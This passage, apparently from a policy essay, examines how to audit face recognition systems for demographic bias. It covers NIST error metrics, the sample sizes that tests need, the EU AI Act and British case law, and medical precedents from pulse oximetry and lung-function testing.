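NIST's public table for one-to-one comparisons includes the Gini coefficient, several ratios, and the lowest and highest false match rates among its 50 groups. The highest rate is the most useful figure for an auditor who has set a ceiling for every group, because it shows how frequent false matches get in the worst case.

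An auditor could also look for algorithms that no other beats on both accuracy and equality. Vemury and Howard report that this reduced 127 candidates to nine. One of the nine missed 0.38% of true matches and scored 0.37 on the Gini-based measure, where lower is more equal. Another missed 0.22% but scored 0.54. The choice between them depends on which errors do more harm in the intended use.

The standard may change soon. DIN's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* lists a new project on it that began in January 2025, three months after the standard's publication.

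### How many people a test needs

Measuring rare errors requires large tests. If a tester sees no errors in n independent trials, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that a false match rate is below one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 independent comparisons with no false matches.

Many good systems would fail this test. A system whose true rate is half the ceiling would average 1.5 false matches and pass only 22% of the time. To give such a system an 80% chance of passing, the tester needs about 1.9 million comparisons and can accept up to 12 false matches.

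If testers compare everyone in a group with everyone else in it, 776 people give 300,000 pairs and about 2,000 people give 1.9 million. Sixty people, the number of Black women in the British police test, give only 1,770 pairs. Even with no false matches, those pairs could only rule out false match rates above about one in 590. The uncertainty is greater still, because the same person appears in many pairs and one face that is easily confused with others can cause many of the errors.

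Missed matches are more common, but each volunteer provides roughly one independent trial. To show that a system meets a 1% ceiling, the tester needs about 300 people per group if there are no misses, or about 1,900 to give a system with a true rate of 0.5% the same 80% chance of passing. For 50 groups as narrowly defined as NIST's, that is 15,000 or 97,000 people. A small supplier can't easily recruit that many, so public bodies have a good reason to run shared tests.

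The result of an audit also depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the audit tests whether the groups differ significantly, a supplier can pass by testing too few people to find a difference. Reliably detecting the gap between miss rates of 0.5% and 1% takes about 4,700 people per group. A supplier that must instead show that every group is below the ceiling will fail if it tests too few people.

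Testers can reduce the problem of small skin-tone groups by measuring skin lightness as a continuous quantity, which the ISO/IEC standard allows. They can then estimate a trend from all the volunteers, as Cook and colleagues did with the travel kiosks. The estimate will still be imprecise for very dark skin if few volunteers have it.

### What the law asks for now

The EU's AI Act classifies remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement, as high-risk. It exempts systems that only confirm someone is who they claim to be, so a one-to-one passport gate isn't in this category. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training and test data for bias and take steps to correct it. Where appropriate, they must tell customers how well the system performs for particular groups. The act sets no maximum error rate or maximum gap between groups.

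To check for ethnic bias, a developer usually needs data on ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) analyses Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, which originally gave developers limited permission to use such data. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader permission in a new Article 4a.

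Developers of high-risk systems may now use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be effective. They must control access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. EU data protection authorities had recommended in January keeping the permission this narrow, according to the National Law Review.

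The new article also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems, but doesn't oblige any of them to test for bias. The operator of a passport gate could therefore rely on it to test for ethnic bias, but wouldn't have to. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties could make it hard to share the ethnicity records with an outside auditor. The duty to delete them could also prevent a retest on the same people after a software update.

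The rules for high-risk uses such as remote identification apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The technical standards meant to explain how to comply are late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, so developers still lack official guidance on how much bias is acceptable.

British law already requires public bodies to look for bias. South Wales Police had scanned crowds in Cardiff with live face recognition. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached its equality duty because it had never tried to find out, directly or through independent verification, whether the software was biased by race or sex.

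The manufacturer had refused to disclose details of its training data on commercial grounds. The judges found this understandable but held that it didn't relieve the police of their own duty. They also didn't accept that having an officer check each match was enough. They didn't find that the software was biased or set an error rate. A force can comply by testing properly and taking the results seriously, so the judgment supports demographic audits but doesn't decide which target they should use.

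### Two precedents from medicine

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining red and infrared light through a finger. It converts the readings into an oxygen level using a calibration curve, which its maker bases on measurements of volunteers. If few of the volunteers have dark skin, the curve may be less accurate for patients with dark skin.

In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood tests from American hospital patients. When the oximeter read a reassuring 92% to 96%, the true oxygen saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients.

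The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded in January 2025 with draft guidance. It proposed that makers test their devices on at least 150 people across the range of skin tones, up from 10 people in its previous guidance, and show that accuracy doesn't differ too much between skin tones. FDA guidance isn't legally binding.

The FDA's proposal would require makers to build an oximeter that works on everyone, rather than have nurses select the patient's skin tone on the device. This resembles a ceiling on each group's error, with an added limit on the gap between groups. An oximeter test can be much smaller than a test of false matches, because every reading shows how large the error is, while most comparisons between strangers only show that no false match occurred.

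Lung-function tests, by contrast, used group-specific settings for decades. A patient blows into a spirometer, and the doctor compares the volume of air with a reference value for healthy people of the same age, sex and height. Many laboratories also adjusted for race, often by lowering the expected value for Black patients by 10% to 15%.

Suppose a white man and a Black man of the same age and height each blow out 3.1 litres, and the reference value for a white man of that age and height is 4 litres. The white man is at 78% of his expected value, below the traditional cut-off of 80%. A 15% adjustment lowers the Black man's expected value to 3.4 litres, so he is at 91% and counts as healthy.

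The American Thoracic Society recommended in 2023 that laboratories replace race-specific reference values for lung function with a single set. One objection to the old values was that they could treat the effects of poverty and pollution as normal for Black people. Under the new values, a Black patient may more easily qualify for treatment or disability payments, but may also be refused a job or an operation that requires healthy lungs. James Diao and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the change would alter the diagnosis of lung impairment for 12.5 million Americans.

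This is a warning about group thresholds, but in face recognition they can't as easily disguise a harm as a natural difference. Testers know whether two pictures show the same person, while doctors have no independent record of how much air each person's lungs ought to hold. Medicine also kept some group settings, since the new reference values still depend on sex.

### The case for a single standard

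The best argument for a single standard is that, with separate thresholds, a gate can reject a traveller on a score that would have admitted someone from another ethnic group. That traveller could reasonably complain even if the two groups had equal error rates. An agency that records ethnicity to set thresholds could also use the records for something else later.

The same score can be weaker evidence of a match in one group than in another, as in the worked example, and a defender of group thresholds can cite this in reply. But this difference is a fault in the software, and a buyer can insist on software without it.

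*The Critics Were Wrong*, by the American technology think tank ITIF, argued that governments should use only the most accurate algorithms because these showed no significant bias in NIST's 2019 tests. It cited 17 leading algorithms that missed at most 0.49% of true matches for Black women and 0.85% for white men. These figures are false non-match rates, but the large gaps between groups were in false matches. NIST found that the most equitable and the most accurate search algorithms overlapped, which supports ITIF's advice to buy better software, but a buyer would still have to check the false matches in each group.

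A single standard can mean the same threshold for every traveller or the same maximum error rate in every group. A system meets both standards if it uses one threshold and keeps every group's error rate within the maximum. A standard for the overall average can hide a group's errors, so a supporter of equal treatment has good reason to want results by group.

### What an accuracy audit leaves out

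Some critics think that accuracy audits measure the wrong thing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, calls for a ban on police use of face recognition "whether it is fully accurate or not" (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). A perfect recogniser could identify everyone at a protest, and a false match rate would not measure that harm.

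Making the software more accurate for a group can increase surveillance of that group. If police put many people from one neighbourhood on a watchlist, officers will stop more of them when the software misses fewer matches. Whether this is good depends on why those people are on the list. Auditors who count every missed match as a failure assume that the system should find everyone on it.

Accuracy audits are still useful despite this objection, because false matches themselves cause harm. NIST cites the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system generated thousands of false positives. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned the company for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. Guariglia also cites a *Washington Post* investigation which found that officers routinely arrested the most likely match without first investigating. A ceiling on each group's error rate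 would expose fewer innocent people to such arrests, though officers could still skip the investigation.

In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal treated the failure to check for bias separately from the discretion that the rules gave individual officers. It found that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that finding would have stood even if the software had passed a test for bias in every group.
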